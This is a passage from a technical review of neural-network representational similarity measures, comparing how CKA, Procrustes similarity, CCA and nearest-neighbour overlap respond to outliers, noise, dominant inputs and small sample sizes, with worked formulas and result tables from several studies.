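*AnchorRep* does not repeat Davari and colleagues' experiment on a larger scale, because it didn't try to lower CKA while keeping the model's outputs fixed. On harmful prompts, where CKA fell, the researchers wanted the model's answers to change, and they did. On harmless prompts, where they wanted the answers to stay the same, the successful version also kept CKA high. When CKA on harmless prompts fell to 0.142, answer quality fell too. This doesn't show that a drop in CKA must reduce answer quality, since another loss discouraged changes to those representations and the researchers weren't looking for a way to change them without affecting the outputs. A direct test would train a language model towards a chosen CKA map, keep its next-token probabilities close to the original's on a wide range of text, and report how often the two models'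 predictions differ.

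## How other measures respond

Most of the experiments in the last two sections changed CKA scores. Any other measure that depends on more than a network's outputs must also respond to some function-preserving changes, but measures may differ in which changes affect them and how large those changes have to be. Researchers have compared measures by optimising random numbers until they score well on a measure, and by checking how well each measure tracks differences in what ordinary networks can do. CKA has particular weaknesses in both kinds of test, and Procrustes similarity does better.

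### Matching random numbers to brain recordings

Cloos and colleagues used electrode recordings from five experiments with monkeys. In two, the monkeys watched coloured moving dots and judged either their colour or their motion. In the others, they reached in one of eight directions, saw objects from eight categories, or looked at textures and noise patterns. For each recording, Cloos and colleagues filled a matrix of the same size with random numbers, then used gradient descent to adjust the numbers until the matrix's similarity to the recording was close to 1.

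As the score rose, they tested whether a linear classifier could read the task from the matrix, for instance whether the monkey was judging colour or motion. If a high score guaranteed that the matrix contained the same information as the recording, the classifier would eventually do as well on the matrix as on the recording. For one of the two moving-dot recordings, from a brain region called the frontal eye field, the CKA score came close to 1, but the classifier remained less accurate on the matrix than on the recording. The same happened with linear regression without cross-validation or regularisation, and with some versions that used both.

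The score at which the matrix contained most of the task information varied widely across measures and recordings. For the other moving-dot recording, from the prefrontal cortex, it ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. A Procrustes similarity above 0.5 was enough for that recording, but the frontal eye field recording required more than 0.8. In some cases the classifier did better on the optimised matrix than on the recording. Cloos and colleagues suspected that optimisation had removed noise, but deleting the recording's weakest principal components did not produce the same improvement, so they left the improvement unexplained.

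The measures disagreed about which recurrent neural networks trained on the same tasks were most similar to the brain recordings.

The experiment shows that the optimised matrices can score highly while containing little task information. It doesn't show that a working neural network could do the same, because nothing computes these matrices from an input and they have no outputs to keep unchanged.

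### Why CKA neglects weak directions

To explain the result, Cloos and colleagues calculated what happens when random noise replaces one principal component of a representation and has the same variance as the component it replaces. In the expanded CKA formula from the first section, each unchanged component matches itself perfectly and contributes its squared variance $\lambda_i^2$. With many inputs, the noise is almost perpendicular to every original component, so it contributes almost nothing. If $\tilde X_k$ is the representation with component $k$ replaced, then

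$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

The loss in CKA is proportional to the square of the component's variance, while the loss in normalised Bures similarity (NBS) is proportional to the variance itself. Suppose a representation has two components with variances of 10 and 1. Replacing the weak one costs 1/101 of the CKA score but 1/11 of the NBS score:

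| Component replaced | CKA | Angular CKA | NBS | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (variance 1) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Strong (variance 10) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Angular CKA takes the angle whose cosine is CKA and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, as Procrustes similarity does. Near a perfect match, a small drop in a cosine means a much larger change in the angle, so both angular scores respond more to weak components than the cosines do. When Cloos and colleagues replaced single components in all five recordings, the scores closely matched the formulas.

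If the weak component distinguishes colour from motion, a matrix can score 0.99 on CKA without containing any of that information. Gradient descent tends to produce such a matrix because it fits the strongest component first. In an artificial example with two components, the optimised matrix captured the weaker one at a much lower score under Procrustes similarity than under CKA. The researchers could predict the score at which each component appeared by replacing the recordings with random data that had the same variances. The order in which components appear therefore depends mainly on how the variance is distributed, not on what the components mean.

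Cloos and colleagues then asked whether a high score on one measure guarantees a high score on another. They chose pairs of target scores, such as 0.9 for Procrustes similarity and 0.3 for CKA, and optimised a matrix to match both as closely as possible. For the frontal eye field recording, a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

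One common version of representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares tables of Euclidean distances by their cosine. It was mostly independent of CKA, but centring the tables before comparing them made the two equivalent. Two studies that report "RSA" may therefore have used measures that respond quite differently.

### Testing measures against what networks can do

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared similarity measures using ordinary trained networks. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore other changes. They began with two simple tests of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

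The first test compared BERT models trained from different random starting weights. Ding and colleagues computed the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of the same model and of a second model, and averaged the results over five pairs of models. Under PWCCA, the weighted version of canonical correlation analysis, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. By this measure, random differences between training runs outweighed differences in depth. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than either was to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance fell between the two and could only distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

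In the second test, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those that explained the least variance. At each stage they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the remaining activations as input, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the representation more than a new random initialization does.

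| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe was 80% accurate before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. Someone could therefore remove all but about 23 of the 768 components, and with them most of the information the probe uses, before CKA changed by more than it does between two training runs.

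The variance formulas explain this. Deleting components rather than replacing them with noise gives a CKA score of $\sqrt{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$ with the original, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$. The NBS formula is the same except that the variances are not squared. In the two-component example, deleting the weak component lowers CKA only to 0.995 and NBS to 0.95.

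The two tests rest on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues compared the measures more systematically. They collected a set of representations, took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference, and measured how far every other representation was from it, both in accuracy and by each similarity measure. A measure did well if its distances from the reference tended to increase with the differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations. A dash means PWCCA was unavailable because the layer had more neurons than there were test images.

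| What differs between the representations | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer and pretraining run | Probe, matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: layer and pretraining run | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: deleted components and pretraining run | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning run | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
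| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: layer and training run | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14: layer and training run | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14: training run | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

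Procrustes distance had the best average on the language tasks, 0.58 compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. It rarely came first but was never far behind the best measure, whereas CKA did badly when components were deleted and PWCCA did badly when the layer varied. On the image tasks, Procrustes distance and CKA were about equal. Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance as a starting point for better measures.

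The fourth row covers 100 copies of BERT that differ only in a random part of their fine-tuning, the last stage of training. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on sentence pairs designed to mislead them ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The measures partly predicted these differences in accuracy from activations on ordinary sentences alone. PWCCA benefited here from its sensitivity to random differences between runs, which had counted against it in the first test.

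The choice of layer mattered as much as the choice of measure. The correlation for CKA was 0.66 at layer 7 but 0.19 at layer 12, where the correlation for the unweighted average of CCA was 0.61.

In the hardest tests, where the networks differed in their whole training run, no measure was very useful. One reason may be that the networks' accuracies varied less. Another possible reason is that accuracy is only a rough measure of behaviour. Apart from networks with deleted components, Ding and colleagues studied only networks produced by ordinary training. Their results support using Procrustes distance to compare such networks, but don't show how the distance would behave if someone deliberately tried to change it.

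### Procrustes similarity under a subset translation

The subset translation from the section on shifting activations is a natural test for Procrustes similarity. Harvey and colleagues note that Procrustes distance does not change when the activations for all inputs shift together, but this invariance does not apply when only some of them shift. The calculations below apply the NBS formula to the same shift that Davari and colleagues analysed for CKA. They are not from a published paper.

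As before, the shifted copy is $Y=X+c\,av^\top$, where the column $a$ marks which inputs moved, $\rho$ is the share of inputs that stayed, $m$ is the mean activation vector of those inputs, and $r$ is the typical length of an activation vector.

1. The matrix in the numerator of NBS is $X^\top Y=X^\top X+c\,(X^\top a)\,v^\top$. When $c$ is large, the second term outweighs the first.
2. The second term has only one nonzero singular value, $c\,\|X^\top a\|$, which equals $c\,n\rho\,\|m\|$.
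3. In the denominator, $\|X\|_F=\sqrt n\,r$, and $\|Y\|_F$ approaches $c\,\|a\|=c\sqrt{n\rho(1-\rho)}$.
4. The distance $c$ cancels, which leaves

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\cdot\frac{\|m\|}{r}$$

The limit for NBS is the square root of $b$, the share of the variance that lies between the moved and unmoved groups. In the four-photograph example, three photographs stay, and their mean has a length of one third of $r$, so the limit is $\sqrt3/3=0.58$. This corresponds to a Procrustes similarity of 0.39. The limit for CKA is 0.47.

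A large shift can therefore sharply lower a Procrustes score too. If a random subset of 10,000 inputs moves far enough, $b$ is about 1/10,000 and NBS falls to about 0.01. As one of ten tight, equally spaced classes moves farther away, NBS and CKA both approach 1/3.

Procrustes similarity has an advantage in how far the inputs have to move. When they move along a direction in which the original activations do not vary, and the choice of inputs has little to do with the original structure, NBS is approximately

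$$\mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho(1-\rho)\,c^2/r^2}}$$

For one outlier, $\rho(1-\rho)$ is about $1/n$, so NBS falls to one half at a distance of $\sqrt{3n}\,r$. With 10,000 inputs, that distance is $173r$, compared with about $74r$ for CKA if the participation ratio is 10. The table shows the effect of moving this outlier away.

| Distance of the outlier | CKA | NBS | Procrustes similarity |
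|---|---|---|---|
| $10r$ | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.94 |
| $39r$ | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| $74r$ | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| $177r$ | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Procrustes similarity is below CKA for small shifts and above it for large ones, falling to one half at a shift of $100r$. It drops early because it converts a cosine to an angle. This helps detect weak differences but also makes the score more sensitive to unimportant ones. A researcher could not tell from a Procrustes similarity of 0.94 whether a single image had moved or all the images had changed slightly.

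As with CKA, larger groups don't have to move nearly as far. A random tenth of the inputs has to move about $5.8r$ to halve NBS, compared with $2.5r$ for CKA. A network could move a whole class more easily than a random set of inputs. With ten tight classes, one class has to move $4.2r$ to halve CKA, $6.5r$ to halve Procrustes similarity and $17r$ to halve NBS.

Procrustes similarity (NBS) is also harder to raise with a shared shift. If two unrelated representations of 10,000 inputs share an outlier, CKA reaches 0.9 when the outlier is at $97r$, but NBS does so only at $300r$. If a random tenth of the inputs is shifted instead, the distances are $3.2r$ and $10r$. NBS requires a shift about three times as long in both cases, but someone who controls both networks could still make it.

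In the joint optimisation by Cloos and colleagues, a high Procrustes similarity forced a high CKA score in their data, but the outlier shows that this is not true of every representation. If the 10,000 inputs have a participation ratio of 1,000 instead of 10, an outlier at $39r$ lowers CKA to 0.20, while NBS is still 0.93 and Procrustes similarity 0.76. When the variance is spread over many directions, each contributes little to CKA, so one new strong direction easily outweighs them.

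Rescaling a neuron and adjusting the next layer to compensate also lowers Procrustes similarity, as an earlier toy example showed. Davari and colleagues tried training a network towards a chosen map of scores only with CKA. The same method could in principle work with Procrustes similarity, since Cloos and colleagues optimised it by gradient descent.

### Canonical correlation analysis and small directions

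Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A subset translation changes a representation only along one direction $v$, so a weighted sum of the neurons does not change if its weights are perpendicular to $v$. A layer of $D$ neurons has $D-1$ independent such sums, so if the original activations vary in every direction, at least $D-1$ of the correlations stay at 1. The average correlation therefore cannot fall below $1-1/D$, however far the inputs move. For a layer of 512 neurons, this minimum is 0.998. In the two-neuron, four-photograph example, the average falls to 0.85.

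Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, tested how outliers affect CKA and two variants of CCA, PWCCA and SVCCA. They took 10,000 representations from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and moved 2% of them, each in its own random direction. As the distance grew, CKA fell to nearly 0, while PWCCA and SVCCA declined less, but still noticeably. Moving representations in many directions at once affects more of the correlations, and both variants take variance into account, which plain CCA does not.

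SVCCA can fail in the same way as CKA. If a shift accounts for more than 99% of the variance, SVCCA with its usual cut-off discards everything else in the shifted copy. This would require moving a random half of the inputs by about $20r$. The score would then depend only on whether the original representation separates the moved inputs from the rest. With 10,000 inputs and ten original dimensions, it would fall to about 0.03.

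Unlike CKA and Procrustes similarity, plain CCA gives every direction equal weight, so changing many directions along which the representation hardly varies can lower the score substantially. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CCA as sensitive to perturbations when a representation has a large condition number, the ratio of its strongest direction to its weakest. It presents SVCCA as a remedy.

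A worked example shows how large the effect can be. A ten-class classifier has a last hidden layer of 512 neurons. On a test set of 10,000 images, the layer's activations form ten tight, equally spaced classes, so nine directions are enough to separate them. The other 503 directions do not affect the label probabilities. Images of the same class typically deviate by a total of only $0.01r$ along these directions. We then add random noise with a total length of $0.1r$ to each image's activations, spread evenly over the 503 directions.

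The network still gives the same probabilities for every image, and the noise adds only 1% to the variance. CKA stays above 0.999 and NBS at 0.995. But in 503 of the 512 directions, the noise is ten times as strong as the original activations, so the old and new activations have little in common there. The average correlation falls to about 0.2, and most of that comes from chance correlations among so many directions.

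Ding and colleagues give a similar explanation for PWCCA's result in the first BERT test. Training from different random weights greatly changes unimportant principal components, while neighbouring layers of one network tend to preserve them. A measure that gives these components too much weight will score two layers of the same network as more similar than matching layers of two networks.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

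Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only the lists of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, it depends on the order of the distances and ignores their exact sizes and the global arrangement of the inputs, so an outlier has little effect. With $k=10$ and 10,000 inputs, an input appears on ten other inputs' lists on average. If it moves far away, another input replaces it on each of those lists. The old and new versions of each list then share 9 of the 11 inputs that appear in either, an overlap of 0.82. Even if the moved input's own list changes completely, the average overlap over all inputs falls by only about 0.0003.

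Moving a whole class may leave nearest-neighbour overlap unchanged. The distances within the class stay the same, so the overlap is unaffected as long as every input's nearest neighbours belong to its own class. Soares and colleagues prove that, with three tight clusters, moving the first from beside the second to beside the third leaves the overlap at exactly 1, even though the clusters are then arranged quite differently. The overlap is therefore insensitive to the shifts that a classifier can most easily produce, which also makes it a poor measure of how a network arranges its classes.

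This robustness depends on how the researcher measures closeness. In the experiment with 2% outliers, the overlap fell to nearly 0, as CKA did, when neighbours were found with the plain dot product, but stayed near 1 with Euclidean distance. Soares and colleagues traced the drop to the dot product, which is commonly used for this purpose. An input with very long activations has a very large dot product with many others, whatever direction they lie in, so the outliers filled the neighbour lists of most of the data. A few extreme inputs may therefore ruin the nearest-neighbour overlap reported in one paper but not in another.

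Small changes to all the inputs are a greater danger. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the expected loss of overlap depends on how many inputs enter or leave an input's set of $k$ nearest neighbours. They note that when data has a moderate number of dimensions, the squared distance to the eleventh neighbour is typically only a few per cent larger than that to the tenth. Noise much smaller than the overall spread of the data can therefore replace many neighbours. CKA depends on the size of the noise relative to the overall spread, and small random errors in the distances lower it only in proportion to their square.

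The ten-class layer from the CCA example is an extreme case. Before the change, images of one class differed by about $0.01r$. The added noise of $0.1r$ is far too small to move an image towards another class, so every image's nearest neighbours still belong to its own class. But the noise now almost entirely determines which images they are. Of an image's ten nearest neighbours among the 999 others in its class, about 1% remain, as expected by chance. The label probabilities do not change. In a real network, the noise could be any detail of the image, such as its background colour, that the earlier layers pass on and the output weights ignore.

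CKA can also stay high when the representation changes. Soares and colleagues prove that if the clusters are far enough apart, shuffling the positions of the images within a cluster leaves CKA close to 1. Neighbour overlap stays at 1 if $k$ is large enough to cover the whole cluster. With a smaller $k$ the overlap can fall, so a high score at one value of $k$ does not guarantee a high score at another.

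The number of probe inputs has a similar effect. Shi and colleagues explain that adding inputs while keeping $k$ fixed brings the neighbours closer, so the measure compares the networks at a finer scale. For a photograph of a dog, the ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 animal photographs may be other dogs, but among a million they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. Two networks can agree at the coarser scale but disagree at the finer one. To keep the scale the same, $k$ has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

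Soares and colleagues propose a triplet similarity index that does not depend on a single $k$. It picks three inputs at random and checks whether the same one of two inputs is closer to the third in both networks. The score is the share of triplets for which this holds, so unrelated networks score about 0.5. If 2% of the inputs move, about 94% of the triplets do not include any of them, so the score between the original and the altered representation cannot fall below 0.94, however far those inputs move. This lower bound drops to 0.73 if 10% of the inputs move, and it does not cover noise that affects every input.

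### Using several measures

Since the measures have different weaknesses, a finding that holds for several of them is less likely to be a quirk of one formula. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) applied this check to an earlier finding, based on linear CKA, that image classifiers trained to withstand adversarial changes to their inputs have very similar representations. Other measures, including a nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=10$, mostly gave the same result, and the paper concludes that the relation between robustness and similarity probably does not depend on CKA. However, on one of the tests similarity was no longer clearly related to robustness, so agreement between measures does not guarantee that a finding holds for other data.

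Agreement between measures offers less protection against someone who deliberately raises the scores. Suppose two unrelated classifiers, each with 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, both carry the same 400 numbers about each image, such as a small copy of the picture, along directions that their output weights ignore. If these numbers are large enough, CKA, Procrustes similarity and nearest-neighbour overlap all approach 1 and average CCA is at least 0.78, but the networks' outputs do not change. This is harder than shifting one class because the earlier layers would need enough capacity to pass the numbers along, but no combination of these measures would reveal it. Model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, tests behaviour instead.

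The table below gives each measure's score between an original layer and an altered copy. The layer is the one from the CCA example, with 512 neurons, ten tight classes of 1,000 images each and 503 ignored directions. Every change is along ignored directions, so the label probabilities stay exactly the same. As in that example, the scores are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments. Nearest-neighbour overlap uses Euclidean distance and $k=10$, and counts shared neighbours as a fraction of all the images that appear in either list. For example, when a random tenth of the images moves, an image that stays keeps about nine of its ten neighbours, for an average overlap of 0.83. An image that moves keeps about one, for an average overlap of 0.06. The average over all images is about 0.75.

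| Change | CKA | NBS | Procrustes similarity | CCA (mean correlation) | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image moves $100r$ | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.50 | at least 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| A random tenth of the images moves $5r$ | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.37 | at least 0.998 | about 0.75 |
| One class moves $10r$ | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.41 | at least 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Every image gets separate noise of length $0.1r$ | above 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.94 | about 0.2 | below 0.01 |

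## Ordinary networks and published conclusions

Most of the changes described so far have to be made deliberately. But in a typical published comparison, a researcher just trains some networks in the usual way, computes their CKA and reports the result. That researcher can object that a measure may work well on ordinary networks even if someone can manipulate it on purpose.

Davari and colleagues largely accept this objection, since they say they do not mean to discredit CKA or the studies that used it. But they claim that subset translations arise naturally in trained networks, and that a researcher might not know when one has occurred. If they are right, an ordinary score can be misleading without any tampering. The best evidence for this comes from large image classifiers.

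### Dominant inputs in large networks

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) investigated why the CKA maps of very wide or deep networks contain blocks of similar layers. They studied residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the microscope images of Patch Camelyon. All the layers in a block share a single principal component that accounts for most of the variance. They measured how far each test image lies along this component and found a small group of images with values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same images had these large values in every layer of the block, and networks without a block had no such group.

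These dominant images look alike. In one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they all had blue backgrounds, while in another with the same architecture but different starting weights, the backgrounds were white. To check that colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues made solid-colour images by copying a photograph's top left pixel across the whole picture. In the first network, solid blue produced larger activations than the original photographs, and solid white produced much smaller ones. The reverse was true in the second network.

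Removing the dominant images also removed the block. The researchers left three 164-layer networks unchanged and recomputed their maps without the 10% of test images that lay furthest along the component. The block disappeared completely in all three, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

The CKA formula explains how so few images can have this effect. Suppose that two layers share one pattern, which carries a share $p$ of the variance in each. The remaining variance is divided equally among $k$ other patterns in each layer, and these have nothing in common between the layers. Then

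$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2/k}$$

With $k=10$, CKA is 0.38 when the shared pattern carries a fifth of the variance and 0.91 when it carries half. A displaced group that contains 10% of the images accounts for half the variance if it lies about 3.3 typical lengths from the rest. A group of 1% has to lie about ten typical lengths away. Two layers could therefore score 0.91 even though they have nothing in common for the other 90% or 99% of the images. (This calculation is not from the paper, and real layers share more than one pattern.)

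Ordinary training can thus produce the same kind of shared shift that raised CKA in an earlier section. Debiased CKA does not prevent the problem, since Nguyen and colleagues used a debiased estimate throughout. Changing the kernel does not prevent it either, because every kernel they tried was sensitive to the dominant images, although the blocks were weaker with RBF and cosine kernels than with the dot product.

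Dominant images can also make networks look less alike. When images with blue backgrounds dominate one network and images with white backgrounds dominate another, CKA between their blocks is low. Yet 164-layer networks from different runs had about 94.4% accuracy, with a reported spread of less than 0.1 points. Changing only the random starting weights can therefore change the similarity score a great deal while barely affecting accuracy.

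Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on any layer whose first principal component carried more than 20% of the variance. The block disappeared and accuracy rose slightly, from 94.4% to 94.5% for the 164-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 75.2% for a 224-layer network on CIFAR-100. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also weakened the block. The researchers warn that such changes to training can affect accuracy in other ways, so the gains may not come from losing the block. They studied large networks trained on small datasets, and say that the largest language models need separate study because their data is much bigger and more varied.

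### Early layers of untrained networks

A different problem affects the layers nearest the input. Davari and colleagues compared a classifier trained normally on CIFAR-10 with two others. One was trained on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorise, and the other was untrained, with random weights. In these layers, the normal network had fairly high CKA with both. Anyone who treats CKA as a sign of how useful a network's features are would conclude that training had added little there.

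That conclusion would be wrong. The filters in the first two layers looked very different in the three networks, but this alone is weak evidence because different filters can pass on the same information. Davari and colleagues got better evidence by training linear probes on each layer's activations. The results supported their view that the three networks' features were not equally useful.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, trace such scores to the input images. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in any early layer, even a random one. The table of dot products for an early layer therefore resembles the table for the raw pixels, and the tables for any two early layers resemble each other. Using 20 CIFAR-10 images, the researchers compared the first layers of two pairs of ResNet-18s.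 One pair was two networks they had scrambled by adding random numbers to every weight. The other was a network trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. CKA was 0.99 for the scrambled pair and 0.95 for the trained pair.

To correct for this, Cui and colleagues subtract the pixel table from each layer's table before comparing them:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K_0$$

$K_0$ contains the dot products between the raw images, and $\hat\alpha$ is the multiplier that leaves the smallest remainder. A further adjustment makes the result a valid kernel again. After this correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

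A larger test compared an ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of these 50 pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of scrambled networks. Scrambling a network meant either adding noise to its weights or shuffling them.

| Block of layers | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffling | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
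| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction makes a large difference in blocks 3 and 4. From block 5 onwards, neither version reliably gives two trained networks a higher similarity score than two scrambled ones. This may be partly because networks trained on different pictures really differ in their later layers.

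Two early layers that both preserve the arrangement of the pixels are similar in that respect, so their high CKA score is correct. But the score isn't evidence of what the networks have learned, because networks that have learned nothing score just as highly.

### More neurons than inputs

A shortage of probe inputs can also raise CKA. When a layer has far more neurons than there are inputs and the activations are random, the activation vectors of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. The table of dot products then has large entries on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. All such tables look alike, so CKA approaches 1 for any two layers of this kind. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximation for two unrelated random matrices with $N$ rows and with $P_1$ and $P_2$ columns, which simplifies to

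$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{N+1}{P_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{N+1}{P_2}\right)}}$$

Comparisons with brain recordings are especially vulnerable because researchers can show each person only a limited number of images. The paper uses functional MRI (fMRI) responses to 720 images. The recordings cover an average of 997 voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) in the primary visual cortex, V1, but only 112 in the left fusiform face area. If a researcher compared each region with a network layer that has 100,000 activations, and all the data were random, the formula would give 0.76 for V1 and 0.37 for the face area. The layer would seem to resemble V1 much more closely, but only because V1 has more voxels.

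The researchers also shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Standard CKA between the fMRI responses and two image classifiers fell only slightly. With magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, it did not fall at all. Debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal, was about 0 for both shuffled and random data. When the recordings were in the correct order, it was small but positive for fMRI. It also reproduced a pattern from earlier work, in which early visual areas most resemble a network's early layers and later areas most resemble its later layers. For MEG, it showed no similarity even in the correct order, possibly because the recordings were too noisy.

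The bias is often negligible when researchers compare artificial networks. Neurons in a real layer are correlated, so a rough estimate of the bias uses the participation ratio in the formula instead of the number of neurons. With 10,000 test images and a participation ratio of 10, two unrelated layers would score about 0.001. With a batch of 128 images and a participation ratio of 100, they would score 0.44, so small batches need the debiased version.

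Debiased CKA has the opposite problem when a recording covers only some of the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then underestimates the true value by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the participation ratios of the full populations. The bias comes from the denominator of CKA, which compares each table with itself and so multiplies each recorded neuron by itself. If two populations have identical representations with a participation ratio of 300, and a researcher records 200 neurons from each, debiased CKA comes to about 0.40 when it should be 1. Chun and colleagues remove the products of a neuron with itself, and in simulations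 their version gave nearly the right value even with few neurons.

The formula implies that this bias should not change how one network's layers rank against one recording, as long as the researcher uses all the neurons in each layer. The recording lowers every layer's score by the same factor. The bias may change a comparison between brain regions, because the regions can differ in both dimensionality and number of recorded neurons.

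### What each kind of conclusion needs

These problems are more serious for some conclusions than for others. The table below sorts some common conclusions by what must be true for the score to support them.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Under one training recipe, layer 5 matches layer 5 of another run better than it matches layer 7 | Any distortion affects the compared pairs about equally |
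| Two training methods or architectures produce different CKA maps | The difference recurs across runs and does not come from the number of neurons or inputs |
| Consecutive layers do nearly the same thing | Their similarity holds for most inputs, and later layers make little use of what differs |
| Two networks compute the same thing | A high score guarantees matching outputs |

A conclusion that relies only on the ranking of similarity scores assumes the least about them. In the matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, linear CKA almost always ranked the right layer highest. Nobody had altered those networks, so the later manipulations do not count against the result. But the result applies to ten-layer networks trained in a particular way. Matching is likely to be much harder in a large network with a block of layers that closely resemble one another within a training run but differ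 greatly between runs.

The claim that two networks compute the same thing needs the most evidence. Yellapragada's cat-and-dog networks show that a high similarity score does not guarantee the same behaviour. Rescaling neurons and other changes that preserve a network's function can lower the score, so a low score does not guarantee different behaviour either. These examples do not show that any particular published claim is false, but a researcher who makes such a claim needs evidence besides the score.

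### Width and depth

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* reported that blocks appear when a network is large relative to its training data. But a large network can be accurate without them. Davari and colleagues retrained wide networks to have a thin network's map with little loss of accuracy, and Nguyen and colleagues used a penalty that removed the block with no loss.

The dominant images also weaken the inference that the layers in a block all do nearly the same thing, because high CKA across the block may describe only a tenth of the test images or fewer. However, the original paper also reports that deleting some of the layers in a block reduced the network's accuracy very little. This direct test of behaviour supports the view that some of the layers are redundant, whatever the cause of the high scores.

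Ordinary training produces blocks in oversized networks, and Nguyen and colleagues found them again on three datasets. Neither manipulation nor the dominant images cast doubt on this observation.

Researchers still infer redundancy from CKA maps. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) compared image classifiers matched for accuracy, some trained on a small set of highly informative examples and others on a larger set of less informative ones. In the classifiers trained on fewer examples, the late layers resembled one another more, and Liu and colleagues concluded that successive layers added little refinement. They also cited the lower participation ratio of the last hidden layer in these networks, which was 10.8 on CIFAR-10, compared with 28.5 in the other group. They interpreted CKA maps of 7-billion-parameter language models similarly.

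The participation ratio provides less independent support than it seems to. If neighbouring layers share a few patterns that carry most of the variance, the participation ratio is low and CKA is high, even if each layer changes everything else. The maps would be more convincing if they looked the same after the researchers removed the images or prompts with the largest activations.

The paper's main finding is a measured difference in behaviour, so it does not depend on this interpretation. Liu and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers by altering images in small steps and counted how many of the altered versions each network still labelled correctly. The average was 1.33 for the networks trained on fewer examples and 3.85 for the others. Doubts about CKA affect their explanation of why the first group was weaker.

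### Transformers and convolutional networks

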